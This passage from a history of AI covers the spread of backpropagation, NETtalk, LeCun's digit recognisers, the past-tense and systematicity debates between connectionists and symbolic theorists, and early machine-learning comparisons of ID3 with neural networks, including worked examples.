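That picture owes much to *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, a short article by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams published in Nature in October 1986. Nature's readers include biologists, physicists and psychologists, few of whom would have come across a thesis on rounding errors. The article also went beyond the calculation to describe what hidden units learn. In the abstract, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams emphasised that these units come to represent important features of the task, although nobody has specified which features matter.

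The 1985 report has a small example of this. Each of eight input patterns switches on one of eight units, and the network has to switch on the matching output unit, but the signal must pass through only three hidden units. The network learned a code, much like binary numbers but with some values of 0.5, that gave each pattern its own combination. People who wanted to know how a brain might form its own concepts had more reason to care about this code than about an efficient way to compute derivatives. They could find the full derivation, with many more experiments, in a book that came out the same year.

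### The Parallel Distributed Processing group

The psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland published the two-volume *Parallel Distributed Processing* in 1986 with colleagues who called themselves the PDP Research Group. "Parallel distributed processing" was largely another term for connectionism.

Few members of the group worked in computer science departments. Rumelhart and Ronald Williams gave their address as the Institute for Cognitive Science at the University of California, San Diego. (Haigh's history places Rumelhart at Stanford, where he moved later.) McClelland was a psychologist, and Terrence Sejnowski worked in a biophysics department. Paul Smolensky had trained as a physicist and David Zipser as a molecular biologist. Francis Crick, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, co-wrote a chapter on the anatomy of the cerebral cortex. The Office of Naval Research, which had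 earlier paid for the Mark I Perceptron, supported the backpropagation report as research on people, through its programme on personnel and training.

Geoffrey Hinton, the exception, belonged to the computer science department at Carnegie Mellon, where Newell and Simon worked. He soon left for the University of Toronto. Haigh recounts in Communications of the ACM that Hinton left partly because he objected to American computer scientists working on the Reagan administration's "Star Wars" missile defence.

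The contents list of Rumelhart and McClelland (1986), *Parallel Distributed Processing*, shows that the first volume is organized like a course. It opens with the case for the approach, sets out a general framework, and then explains one learning method per chapter, with backpropagation in chapter 8. The second volume applies the methods to psychology and biology. One of its networks, which learned the past tenses of English verbs, started a long argument about whether such models can explain language.

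The handbook followed in 1988, with programs that readers could run themselves. Its later editions still introduce backpropagation with exclusive-or. Students calculate the error signals by hand, predict whether learning will speed up, and then check. They also retrain the network from other random weights and describe in logical terms what each hidden unit computes, which is not always OR and AND. The hints recommend small networks because students can learn a lot from five units. A psychology student could repeat the field's central experiment in an afternoon, which seems to explain the method's spread at least as well as the Nature article does.

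### NETtalk

The toy problems did not show whether backpropagation would work on large, irregular tasks. Pronouncing written English is one such task. The *a* is long in "brave" and "gave" but short in "have." Commercial speech machines such as DEC's DECtalk stored the pronunciations of common and irregular words in a table and applied rules to the rest.

In *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) used examples to train a network called NETtalk to pronounce English. It took in seven letters at a time and output the sound of the middle one. Each letter position had 29 input units, one for each letter of the alphabet and three for punctuation and word boundaries, for a total of 203. These fed 80 hidden units, which fed 26 output units. The network had 18,629 weights, including thresholds.

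In one experiment, a network was trained on 1,024 words of a young child's recorded speech. At first it gave the same vowel for every vowel and the same consonant for every consonant, so it babbled. Then it learned where words begin and end, and after ten passes through the training text a listener could follow it. After 50 passes it got 95% of the sounds right. On the next 439 words from the same child, which were not used in training, it got 78% right.

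In another experiment the network learned the 1,000 commonest words in a pocket dictionary, which are also among the most irregular.

| Network and test | Sounds correct |
|---|---|
| No hidden units, on the 1,000 training words | 82% |
| 120 hidden units, on the 1,000 training words | 98% |
| 120 hidden units, on the whole dictionary of 20,012 words, with no further training | 77% |
| 120 hidden units, on the whole dictionary after five training passes through it | 90% |

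The 77% is the fairest measure of how the network did with new words, although it includes the 1,000 words the network had already learned. It also counts sounds rather than words, so a great many words must have contained a mistake. In the first row, a network with a single layer of weights, which Rosenblatt could have trained, got four sounds in five right. The hidden units helped with the exceptions.

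The network learned the link between letters and sounds without being given any rule of English spelling, but the experimenters supplied much of the rest. They chose the seven-letter window and described each sound by 21 features, mostly phonetic ones such as whether the vocal cords vibrate and where the tongue goes, instead of giving it a separate output unit. They also matched letters to sounds in the training text and marked the silent letters. The voice came from DECtalk, whose own rules for pronouncing letters were switched off.

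Sejnowski and Rosenberg then tried to find out how NETtalk worked. Each input strongly activated about a fifth of the hidden units, and most units took part in several regularities. They trained three networks from different random starts and got completely different weights, but in all three the patterns of hidden activity fell into the same groups, with vowels cleanly separated from consonants. They also wrote that NETtalk was too simple to be a good model of how children learn to read, since children can already talk when they start.

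### Reading zip codes and cheques

LeCun moved to Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, where his group worked on reading handwritten zip codes, a task the US Postal Service wanted machines to do. For *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (1989), LeCun, Boser and colleagues took 7,291 training digits and 2,007 test digits from envelopes that had passed through the Buffalo post office, and added printed digits in many fonts to both sets.

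A network with a separate weight for every connection would have had far too many weights to learn from so few examples, so the group reduced the number by making two assumptions about pictures. Because useful features, such as the end of a stroke, are small, each unit in the first hidden layer received signals from a patch of only 5 by 5 pixels. A feature that matters in one place probably matters in others, so 576 units, each connected to a different patch, shared the same 26 weights (25 for the pixels and one for the threshold). Together these units made a map of where one feature occurred, and the first layer had four such maps. The next layer averaged neighbouring positions so that a slightly shifted digit would give almost the same result. The network then repeated both steps before the ten output units. It had 98,442 connections but only 2,578 independent weights.

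After 30 passes, which took about three days on a workstation, the network misread 3.4% of the test digits. All the mistakes were on handwritten digits, about 4.6% of which it misread. The network could also reject doubtful digits. Rejecting 9% of the handwritten ones reduced its errors to 1%, but the group chose the cut-offs using the test digits, which makes the result look better than it would on new digits. About half of the mistakes occurred because digits were badly separated from their neighbours, and another quarter because digits were wrongly labelled.

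*Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) describes an earlier network from the same group. Karpathy, who rebuilt it 33 years later, reports in *Deep Neural Nets* that it had 9,760 weights and misread 5.0% of the handwritten test digits. He believes it was the first real-world use of a network trained end to end by backpropagation. The later network had about a quarter as many weights and did slightly better, though the added printed digits may have helped.

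So people still supplied much of the knowledge, but through the network's design and the preparation of its data rather than through written rules like MYCIN's. The designers decided which connections could exist and which had to share the same weight, and backpropagation found the weights without anyone writing down what a 7 looks like. Before the network received an image, Postal Service contractors had located the zip code on the envelope and separated its digits, steps that LeCun and colleagues called very hard in themselves, and another program had scaled each digit to 16 by 16 pixels.

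Haigh reports that NCR built Bell Labs' digit recognition into its commercial cheque-reading machines in 1996, after field trials. Because reading a cheque takes more than recognising single digits, the system also relied on other techniques the group had developed for this.

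## The argument over whether networks can explain structured thought

Neural networks could be useful for tasks such as reading zip codes, but the PDP group also wanted them to explain how people think. Its best-known attempt was a network that learned the past tenses of English verbs. David Rumelhart and James McClelland offered it as evidence that children can talk as if they were following a rule without having the rule in their heads. Symbolic AI researchers and most linguists of the time assumed that children did have such rules in their heads.

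In 1988, the journal Cognition published two long attacks, one on the past-tense network and the other on connectionism as a theory of thought. They ran back to back in the same volume and then appeared in the book *Connections and Symbols*. Pinker (1988), who co-wrote one of them, also took the argument to AI researchers on a mailing list. The past-tense network became a classroom example. In *Artificial neural networks, child development and the 'U-shaped curve'*, McConville and Thompson (2012) used it to teach students at Edinburgh about neural networks.

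### The past-tense network

Children learning English often say "went" correctly at first, then say "goed" or "wented", and later go back to "went". They also tend to say "ricked" if an experimenter convinces them that "rick" is a verb. The usual explanation of both was that the child has discovered a rule, "add -ed", and applies it too widely.

Rumelhart and McClelland, in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986), reproduced this sequence with 460 input units for the verb, 460 output units for its past tense, and a weight from every input to every output. The network had no hidden layer and learned by Rosenblatt's rule, without backpropagation. Each unit stood for a combination of features in three neighbouring sounds. For example, one unit came on for any word with a vowel between two consonants of the class that includes *k* and *m*, as in "came".

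Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, for ten passes. They then added 410 less common verbs, 334 of them regular, and trained it on all 420 for another 190 passes. Performance on the common irregular verbs dropped as soon as they added the new verbs. For about twenty passes the network responded more strongly with forms like "comed" than with "came", and then it slowly recovered. By the end it made almost no errors on the 420 verbs.

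The harder test used 86 verbs that were not in the network's training set. The network produced "wept" for "weep" and "clung" for "cling", so it had learned some of the patterns among irregular verbs. For the 72 regular verbs, a separate program converted the network's output into possible words and gave each a strength between 0 and 1. Rumelhart and McClelland counted any word above 0.2 as a response.

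| Response to a new regular verb | Verbs (of 72) |
|---|---|
| Only the correct form | 48 |
| The correct form and at least one wrong form | 12 |
| Only wrong forms | 6 |
| Nothing above 0.2 | 6 |

Rumelhart and McClelland pointed out that 60 of the 66 verbs that got any response had the correct form among their responses. Pinker and Prince, in *On Language and Connectionism* (1988), counted 24 failures out of 72 because they accepted only the verbs in the top row. They called 20 of the failures serious, including "membled" for "mail", "toureder" for "tour" and "steppeded" for "step". "Mailed" and "toured" had also passed the threshold, which makes those two errors look a little less bad. But people have to say one word, and they do not hesitate between "mailed" and "membled".

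Rumelhart and McClelland answered by pointing to a 1958 experiment by Jean Berko, in which young schoolchildren gave the regular past tense of invented verbs only 51% of the time. This helps defend the network as a model of a six-year-old, but not as a model of an adult.

### What Pinker and Prince found wrong

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at MIT, and the linguist Alan Prince called the network a tour de force but spent most of a very long paper criticizing it. Some of their objections concern how it represented words. Its three-sound units recorded the order of the sounds only where the triples overlapped. In the Australian language Oykangand, "albal" means straight and "albalbal" means ramrod straight. Both words break down into the same triples, so the scheme cannot tell them apart. It also missed the similarity between "slit" and "silt", which sound alike but have no triples in common.

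The scheme also made impossible languages easy to learn. A network of this type can learn to reverse every word, turning "pit" into "tip", as easily as it can learn to copy every word, though no known language forms words by reversal.

Their most damaging objection was to the training. The share of regular verbs jumped from 20% to 80% between the two stages, and the network began producing "comed" at that point. Pinker and Prince checked records of four children's speech and found that about half of the children's verbs were regular at every stage, with no jump before the errors began. Children also go from "feet" to "foots", although irregular plurals are rare from the start. One boy said "feet" nine times in the recorded samples before his first "foots" at three years and nine months.

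They proposed two mechanisms instead, memory for irregular verbs and a rule for regular ones. In a study by Stan Kuczaj, the best predictor of children's mastery of irregular pasts was age, and so how long they had been hearing the forms. Mastery of regular pasts was associated with the average length of their utterances, a measure of grammatical development. It is not obvious why a network that handles both kinds of verb with the same weights would show this difference.

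The objections to the triples and to the training mix apply to one model, and a better one could avoid them. Over the following years both sides built better programs, and each reported beating the other's on unseen verbs. A more general objection is that the network had no way to represent "any verb stem". It could learn what to do with stems that sounded like those in its training data, but the rule "add -ed" applies however the stem sounds. Pinker and Prince blamed this for the network's failure to produce any past tense for "jump" and "pump".

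McClelland did not accept that people have such a rule. He and Patterson argued that if children acquire a rule for regular past tenses, they should do so suddenly, and it should apply regardless of a verb's sound or meaning. On their reading of the evidence, acquisition is gradual, and sound and meaning both matter. Seidenberg and Plaut (2012), themselves connectionists, looked back after 25 years and wrote that it was not clear which side had won, though the network had turned research on language towards the statistics of what learners hear.

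### The systematicity argument

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn sought an objection that would apply to any network, however improved. They compared networks with what they called Classical models, which are essentially the physical symbol systems of Newell and Simon. A Classical model has complex expressions made of simpler ones, and its processes respond to that structure.

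Suppose a machine has to conclude A from "A and B". A Classical machine has a rule that turns anything of the form "P and Q" into P. The expression "A and B" contains the expression "A", and the rule extracts it. A simple network has one node labelled "A and B" whose activity switches on another node labelled "A". The second node is not part of the first. The labels are for the reader, and the network would run the same way with different ones.

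The argument then has four steps:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. Symbol systems explain this, because they build both thoughts out of the same parts.
3. Networks permit it but do not guarantee it. A network can have a node for one thought and none for the other.
4. Therefore networks either fail to explain how people think, or they succeed by implementing a symbol system, and then the symbol system gives the psychological explanation.

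Fodor and Pylyshyn argued from systematicity because connectionists had rejected an older argument, that people can understand an unlimited number of sentences and so must build them from parts. Rumelhart and McClelland had objected that people cannot follow sentences like "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". The argument from systematicity avoids this objection because it relies only on short sentences that everyone understands.

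A connectionist could decide to build only networks that have both nodes. Fodor and Pylyshyn anticipated this and said that it was not enough "just to stipulate systematicity". They argued that connectionists also had to explain what mechanism makes every mind systematic.

### How systematic thought is

Fodor and Pylyshyn supported the first step mainly by asking readers to consider the alternative. Someone who learned English from a phrase book might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers are never like this. Fodor and Pylyshyn extended the claim to animals, expecting that an animal that could learn to choose a picture of a square larger than a triangle could also learn to choose one of a triangle larger than a square. They admitted that this was an empirical question and said they were "prepared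 to bet" on the answer.

Paul Smolensky, a member of the PDP group, doubted that thoughts divide so neatly into reusable parts. He suggested that the representation of "coffee" would differ between "can with coffee", "tree with coffee" and "man with coffee", and that these versions would share only a family resemblance. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied with the example that turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. If "slower than" means something a little different each time, they argued, it is hard to see why the conclusion follows.

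Smolensky's larger theory, summarised in Chauvet's *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018), divides the mind into two processors. A conscious processor applies rules that people can put into words, such as those in a textbook. An intuitive processor does most of the mind's processing, and its elements are finer-grained than the concepts people use to describe a task. Smolensky called this level subsymbolic and expected symbolic reasoning to emerge from it. Fodor and Pylyshyn's paper already quotes the theory, so it cannot have been simply a reply to them, although Chauvet describes it as a rebuttal.

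The division does not solve the problem. Nobody consciously applies a rule to understand "the girl loves John", so the systematic behaviour would have to come from the intuitive processor, which Smolensky said was a network.

### Whether symbol systems guarantee it

The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa questioned the second step. A symbol system need not be systematic, and a tiny grammar is enough to show it:

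- sentence → subject + verb + object
- subject → John
- verb → loves
- object → the girl

A grammar can have parts, rules and structure and still produce only "John loves the girl", if "John" is its only subject and "the girl" its only object. To also produce "The girl loves John", it needs a single category of noun phrase that can fill both positions. English works that way, but nothing in the definition of a symbol system requires it. Fodor and Pylyshyn would not let connectionists simply stipulate that a network can have both thoughts, so it seems unfair for them to stipulate a grammar that allows both sentences.

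Their partial answer was that a structured theory would "have to go out of its way" to allow one sentence and not the other. That is fair, since a grammar with one category of noun phrase is simpler than a grammar with two. But it makes systematicity only a natural result of a symbol system, not a guaranteed one, and a connectionist may be able to make a similar claim for some networks.

### Putting structure into a network

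The third step assumes that a network's representations have no internal structure. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, objected that connectionists had already tried many times to put structured representations into networks, so structure could not be what divided the two sides.

The philosopher David Chalmers argued in *Why Fodor and Pylyshyn Were Wrong* (1990) that the case against networks must contain a mistake because it proves too much. Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that a network can implement a symbol system. If their argument showed that no network can have representations whose meaning depends on their parts, it would also rule out networks that implement symbol systems.

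This objection works against some of their blunter sentences, such as "the mind cannot be a PDP". It works less well against their careful position, which is that such a network has structured representations only when one describes it as a symbol system, and that psychology needs this description. A network that has usable structure without storing symbols as separate pieces would be a real problem for them.

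Smolensky, in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990), developed a method for this. It treats a structure as a set of roles, each with a filler. In "John loves the girl", John fills the role of lover and the girl fills the role of loved. (The verb would be a third filler, left out here to keep the numbers small.) Each filler and each role is a pattern of activity over a few units:

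- John = (1, 2)
- the girl = (3, 1)
- lover = (1, 1)
- loved = (1, −1)

Adding the two fillers gives (4, 3) regardless of who loves whom, so addition alone loses the structure. Smolensky's method first multiplies each number in the filler by each number in its role, which takes four units, and then adds the results.

| | John loves the girl | The girl loves John |
|---|---|---|
| Lover × its filler | (1, 1, 2, 2) | (3, 3, 1, 1) |
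| Loved × its filler | (3, −3, 1, −1) | (1, −1, 2, −2) |
| Sum | (4, −2, 3, 1) | (4, 2, 3, −1) |

The sums differ, and the fillers can be recovered from them. For the lover in the left-hand column, multiplying the first pair of units by the lover pattern and adding gives 4 × 1 + (−2) × 1 = 2. The second pair gives 3 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 4. The squares of the numbers in the lover pattern add up to 2, so dividing both results by 2 gives (1, 2), the pattern for John. The same steps with the loved pattern give (3, 1), the pattern for the girl.

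This works because the two role patterns are at right angles (1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0), so the contribution of one role cancels when the network looks up the other. According to Penn's lecture slides, *Tensor Product "Variable Binding" and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, the network can recover the fillers with the simple Hebbian learning rule if the patterns are at right angles and have length 1. If the patterns are only linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, it needs the Widrow-Hoff rule.

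The drawback is that these representations get large. Combining a filler of 100 numbers with a role of 10 numbers takes 1,000 units, and putting one sentence inside another multiplies that number again.

No unit in the sum stands for John, and no group of units contains his pattern. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that the parts of such a representation are therefore not actually present and cannot cause anything, whereas a Classical expression contains its parts. Their argument seems too strict. The next layer of a network can recover the lover with a weighted sum, which it computes anyway, so whether John is the lover or the loved can easily affect what the network does next. Chalmers answered Fodor and McLaughlin with experiments in which networks performed structure-sensitive operations directly on distributed representations. In one, a network turned the encoding of an active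 sentence into the encoding of its passive without first unpacking it into words.

A tensor-product network that can put any filler in any role can represent both sentences about John and the girl. Smolensky built this ability into the design, much as a linguist builds it into a grammar by using a single category of noun phrase. Whether the network is an alternative to a symbol system or a way of building one depends on how broadly "symbol" is defined. Philosophers still discuss the problem as a dilemma, as in *Systematicity redux*: a connectionist who cannot explain systematicity has an inadequate theory, and one who explains it by implementing a language of thought has no rival theory.

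### Experiments on compositional generalisation

Nobody designed the roles and fillers in an ordinary trained network, so it matters whether training alone produces systematic behaviour. In 2018 the cognitive scientist Brenden Lake and the linguist Marco Baroni built a test of this called SCAN. It has about 20,000 simple commands, such as "jump twice" or "walk and look left", and the network has to output the matching sequence of actions. They tested recurrent networks, which read a command word by word and carry a running state from one word to the next.

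When Lake and Baroni trained the networks on a random 80% of the commands and tested them on the rest, they got more than 99% right. The two researchers then changed the split so that the networks saw "jump" only by itself in training, but saw other verbs in many commands like "walk twice" and "look twice". On new commands that contained "jump", even the best network got only about 1% right. This is close to what Fodor and Pylyshyn had predicted, and the random split alone would not have shown it. The networks also did badly on commands that required longer sequences of actions than any in training, with a best score of about 21%.

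Lake and Baroni published a reply to their own result in Nature in 2023. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on a long series of small invented languages. Each language gave words new meanings, which the network had to work out from a few examples and then use to interpret new combinations. Twenty-five people did a similar task with nonsense words and coloured circles and gave the systematic answer about 81% of the time. The network did so about 82% of the time and made some of the same mistakes, such as assuming that every word stands for one circle. With this training, the error rate on the "jump" test fell below 1%, but the network still failed completely on sequences longer than those it had practised.

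Fodor and Pylyshyn had asked for a mechanism that makes minds systematic. Practice is a candidate, at least for the kinds of combination a learner has practised. But Lake and Baroni designed the practice to reward systematic answers, and a critic could raise the same objection that Pinker and Prince raised to the jump from 20% to 80% regular verbs.

Large language models have done well on SCAN without such special training. In 2022 researchers at Google gave one of OpenAI's models 14 worked examples that showed how to break a command into shorter ones. The model then solved at least 99% of the test, including the longer sequences, so the original test no longer distinguishes networks from people.

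A different weakness appeared in 2023, when Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that models trained on a fact in one direction often could not produce it in the other. GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent far more often than it named the celebrity when given the parent. It could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but when given her name it could not name her son. This looks like knowing that John loves the girl without knowing that the girl is loved by John. The models did not have this trouble when the fact was in the prompt. The failure was therefore in recalling what they had learned, and people have a milder version of it, such as difficulty reciting the alphabet backwards.

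Fodor and Pylyshyn wrote in 1988 that Classical architecture was the only mechanism known to produce pervasive systematicity. These results show that it is no longer the only mechanism known to produce systematic behaviour, since networks without a built-in grammar now behave systematically over a wide range of tasks.

Language models are much weaker evidence about human minds. A model is trained on far more words than a child hears, and two systems can reach the same answers by different methods. Pinker and Prince made the same point about the past tense, writing that mimicking data in a contrived environment "tells us nothing about the psychology of the child". The same is true of symbolic programs. MYCIN matched specialists at choosing antibiotics, but few people would take that as proof that doctors reason with certainty factors, as MYCIN did.

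A network with a high score may also have learned to implement a symbol system, which Fodor and Pylyshyn would have taken as support for their view. By their definition, that depends on whether the parts of its representations cause its behaviour. To find out, researchers have to change those parts inside the network, for example by swapping the lover and the loved, and check whether the answer changes to match.

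## How machine learning began as symbolic AI and admitted neural networks

The dispute over verbs and systematicity was about how people think. In the same years, another group of AI researchers was trying to get programs to learn, a field it called machine learning. Symbolic researchers founded the field and at first took little notice of neural networks. Within ten years its journal was publishing work on both neural networks and decision trees, largely because researchers could evaluate both kinds of program with the same test.

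### The first book and the first journal

Carnegie Mellon University held the First Machine Learning Workshop in the summer of 1980. *Machine Learning: An Artificial Intelligence Approach* (Michalski, Carbonell and Mitchell, 1983) followed and contained sixteen chapters. Herbert Simon wrote an introductory chapter and co-wrote another on BACON, a program that rediscovered regularities such as Ohm's law from measurements. Other chapters described programs that learned rules of thumb for solving integrals or identified the faulty method a pupil was using in algebra.

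The publisher of *Machine Learning* calls it the first available text on its subject. Nilsson's *Learning Machines* had come out eighteen years earlier, so the claim holds only if learning by adjusting weights is a different subject. Peter Norvig, later co-author of the standard AI textbook, wrote in his *Review of Machine Learning* that the book contained "almost no mention of neurological models". He also remarked that the program BACON might seem more like statistics than AI because it analysed numbers.

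The three editors knew about the older work. In *Machine Learning*, an AI Magazine survey with the same main title as the book, Carbonell, Michalski and Mitchell (1983) traced the field from early neural networks to the knowledge-intensive methods of the day. They attributed the new interest in learning to the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, the slow work of getting rules from experts.

The journal *Machine Learning* began in 1986, the year the *Parallel Distributed Processing* volumes appeared. In its opening editorial, *On Machine Learning*, Pat Langley (1986) wrote that the field shared AI's "bias towards symbolic representations rather than numeric ones", though it did not exclude numeric ones. Like Newell, Langley recalled that learning had gone with pattern recognition when that field and AI separated. He placed the new field much closer to AI and cognitive science than to pattern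 recognition, so its founders were bringing learning back to AI without the methods that had left with it.

The first issue had four papers. One was about decision trees, and another was about explanation-based learning, in which a program uses what it already knows to explain a single example and draws a general rule from the explanation. Simon and Newell, who had proposed the physical symbol system hypothesis, each co-wrote one of the other two. Simon's was about how early chemists made their discoveries, and Newell's was about a general architecture for the mind. None of the four used a neural network.

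Langley also told future authors that most papers should describe a running system that shows evidence of improvement over time. A neural network could meet that requirement as well as a symbolic program could.

### How ID3 builds a decision tree

*Induction of Decision Trees* (Quinlan, 1986) described ID3, a program by the Australian computer scientist Ross Quinlan, and presented learning as a way round the bottleneck of getting rules from experts. Interviews with an expert typically produced a few rules per day, and a complex expert system could need hundreds or thousands. ID3 came out of a challenge from the AI researcher Donald Michie, who wanted a program to decide, from patterns on the board alone, whether a king and knight would lose to a king and rook within a fixed number of moves.

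Quinlan's worked example has 14 Saturday mornings, nine suitable for an unspecified activity and five not. The four features of each morning are outlook, temperature, humidity and wind. ID3 first tests the feature that removes the most uncertainty about whether a morning is suitable.

It measures uncertainty in bits. For a group with *p* suitable and *n* unsuitable mornings, the uncertainty, or entropy, is

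*I*(*p*, *n*) = −[*p*/(*p* + *n*)] log₂[*p*/(*p* + *n*)] − [*n*/(*p* + *n*)] log₂[*n*/(*p* + *n*)]

Entropy is 1 bit when the group is evenly divided, as with a coin toss, and 0 when all its members have the same answer. For nine suitable mornings and five unsuitable ones it is 0.940. Asking about the outlook divides the mornings into three groups:

| Outlook | Suitable | Unsuitable | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
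| Sunny | 2 | 3 | 0.971 |
| Overcast | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Rain | 3 | 2 | 0.971 |

The average entropy after the question, with each group weighted by its size, is

(5/14 × 0.971) + (4/14 × 0) + (5/14 × 0.971) = 0.694

Splitting on outlook therefore gains 0.940 − 0.694 = 0.246 bits. The same calculation gives 0.151 bits for humidity, 0.048 for wind and 0.029 for temperature, so ID3 puts outlook at the top of the tree.

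It then repeats the procedure inside each group. The overcast mornings need no further test. Among the sunny ones, all three with high humidity are unsuitable and both with normal humidity are suitable. Among the rainy ones, both windy mornings are unsuitable and the three calm ones are suitable. The finished tree classifies all 14 mornings correctly without using temperature. Each path through the tree can be read as a rule that an expert could check, such as "IF the outlook is sunny AND the humidity is high, THEN unsuitable".

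Many other trees would fit the 14 mornings. Quinlan preferred simple ones because they are more likely to reflect a real relationship and so to classify new mornings correctly. ID3 chooses questions one at a time, without searching all the trees or revisiting earlier choices, so it can miss a simpler tree. The gain measure also favors features with many values. If the table included the date, each morning would form its own group and the date would gain the full 0.940 bits, although it would not help classify next Saturday morning.

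ID3 was fast. It grew a tree from a random subset of the examples, added some of the examples that the tree got wrong, and grew a new tree. A few rounds were usually enough, even with 30,000 examples. Companies sold programs based on ID3, and Westinghouse said that one of these programs had raised revenue from a fuel-enrichment application by more than ten million dollars a year.

### A test that both kinds of program could take

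A decision tree and a neural network trained by backpropagation have very different structures, but both learn from a list of examples, each with its features and the right answer. Both can then give an answer for a new example. A researcher can therefore train both on some of the examples and count how many of the rest each gets right, without first settling whether intelligence requires symbols.

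Such a count means little unless researchers use the same data, and the lack of common data had been a problem for pattern recognition in the 1960s. Machine learning got common data from the University of California, Irvine, where Langley worked when he wrote the editorial. From 1987, David Aha and other graduate students there ran an electronic archive of data sets that anyone could copy, which became known as the UCI repository.

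By 1987 neural network researchers had their own meeting, the conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS), first held that year in Denver and attended by physicists, engineers, neuroscientists and computer scientists. According to Shavlik (1994), in *Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning*, the symbolic and network communities had both grown explosively, largely independently of each other, and had become less separate only in the last few years. Shavlik dates direct comparisons from 1989, when three papers at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence compared symbolic learners with backpropagation. The same conference had decided in 1971 to stop accepting papers on pure pattern recognition.

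### Three methods on five data sets

One of the three teams extended its work into a much fuller study, *Symbolic and Neural Learning Algorithms* (Shavlik, Mooney and Towell, 1991). It tested ID3, the perceptron, and a backpropagation network with one hidden layer on five data sets. Four came from earlier work on symbolic learning and one from NETtalk, the network that learned to pronounce English.

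They trained each program on two thirds of the examples in every category and tested it on the remaining third. They repeated this for ten random divisions of each data set and averaged the results. The full NETtalk data set was too large for this, so in the repeated trials they used only the examples in which the letter to pronounce was an *a*. The table gives the share of unseen examples that each program got right, followed by its training time in seconds.

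| Data set | Examples and classes | ID3 | Perceptron | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soybean diseases | 289 cases, 17 diseases | 89.0%, 161 s | 92.9%, 36 s | 94.1%, 5,260 s |
| Chess endgame | 591 positions, win or not | 97.0%, 33 s | 93.9%, 970 s | 96.3%, 34,700 s |
| Hearing disorders | 226 patients, 24 disorders | 75.5%, 66 s | 73.5%, 13 s | 77.7%, 19,000 s |
| Heart disease | 296 patients, diseased or healthy | 71.2%, 69 s | 60.5%, 771 s | 80.6%, 4,060 s |
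| Letter *a* | 444 letters, 18 sounds | 63.1%, 378 s | 57.2%, 472 s | 66.4%, 234,000 s |

Backpropagation was significantly more accurate than ID3 on soybeans and heart disease. On the other three data sets, the differences were small enough to be due to chance. When the team trained all three programs on a larger NETtalk set of 808 common words, ID3 got 64.8% of the letters right, backpropagation 63.0% and the perceptron 49.2%.

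On average, backpropagation took about 150 times as long as ID3, even though its program was in efficient C code and the other two were in unoptimised Lisp. It took 65 hours to learn from some 300 examples of the letter *a*. The team needed more than two years of processor time, most of it from workstations that would otherwise have been idle.

The perceptron did surprisingly well. Twenty-two years after Minsky and Papert's book, Rosenblatt's learning rule came within a few points of the newer methods on three of the five data sets, and it beat ID3 by a significant margin on soybeans. A weighted sum could perfectly separate the soybean diseases in all ten training sets, and it could do the same for the hearing disorders.

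Shavlik and colleagues thought the three programs most likely scored similarly because people had chosen the features with great care. For instance, it had taken considerable human effort to describe chess positions in terms that made learning possible. If they were right, people had done much of the difficult work before any of the programs started, and the similar scores are weak evidence that the methods are equally good. They called for harder problems and recommended trying a perceptron before anything more elaborate.

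### Where trees and networks differ

Backpropagation had its largest lead on heart disease, the only set with numerical features. A tree can only test whether a number such as a patient's blood pressure is above some threshold, while a network can use the number itself. This difference might explain the lead, but results from other studies of the time were mixed. Les Atlas and colleagues had compared backpropagation with a decision-tree program on three sets, and the network's only statistically significant lead came on a set with numerical features. Sholom Weiss and Ioannis Kapouleas had used four sets that all contained numbers, and the same decision-tree program beat backpropagation on two of them.

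The evidence about noise is better. Shavlik and colleagues changed some feature values at random and deleted others. Backpropagation handled wrong values slightly better than ID3 and had a clearer advantage with missing ones. ID3's decision trees test one feature at a time, so one wrong value near the top can send an example down the wrong branch. A network adds up evidence from all the features at once, so a single error matters less.

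Adding up evidence also suits some problems better than others. Suppose a patient has an infection whenever at least three of five findings are present. One threshold unit can represent this with five weights of 1 and a threshold of 3. The same condition takes ten IF-THEN rules, one for each way of choosing three findings from five, and a tree has to spread these combinations over many branches. In another experiment, Towell, Shavlik and Michiel Noordewier trained both methods to recognise stretches of DNA called promoters. Backpropagation got 92% right and ID3 82%, though from only 106 examples. Their explanation was that a promoter works if enough of several possible chemical bonds form.

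A large enough decision tree or neural network can represent any yes-or-no function of yes-or-no features. The two methods differ in which of the many functions that fit the training data they are likely to find, a preference called inductive bias. Most symbolic learners favour short rules, and many functions that networks learn easily would take very long rules to express. Shavlik and colleagues concluded that it can be misleading to call one method symbolic and the other subsymbolic, since both "are essentially solving the same learning problem".

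### Why the network pronounced English better

Shavlik and colleagues mostly measured how much the methods differed in performance. In *A Comparison of ID3 and Backpropagation for English Text-to-Speech Mapping*, Dietterich, Hild and Bakiri (1995) tried to find out why backpropagation was clearly ahead on one task. They trained both methods on 1,000 random words from NETtalk's dictionary and tested them on another 1,000.

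NETtalk's code described each combination of sound and stress by 26 ones and zeros, so pronouncing a letter meant answering 26 yes-or-no questions. Dietterich and colleagues grew a separate decision tree for each question and trained a single network with 160 hidden units to answer all 26. They then picked whichever of the 324 legal combinations came closest to the 26 answers. The trees got 65.6% of the letters right and the network 70.6%. For whole words, in which every letter had to be right, the scores were 9.6% and 13.6%. The gap remained when the team repeated the experiment with four more random selections of words.

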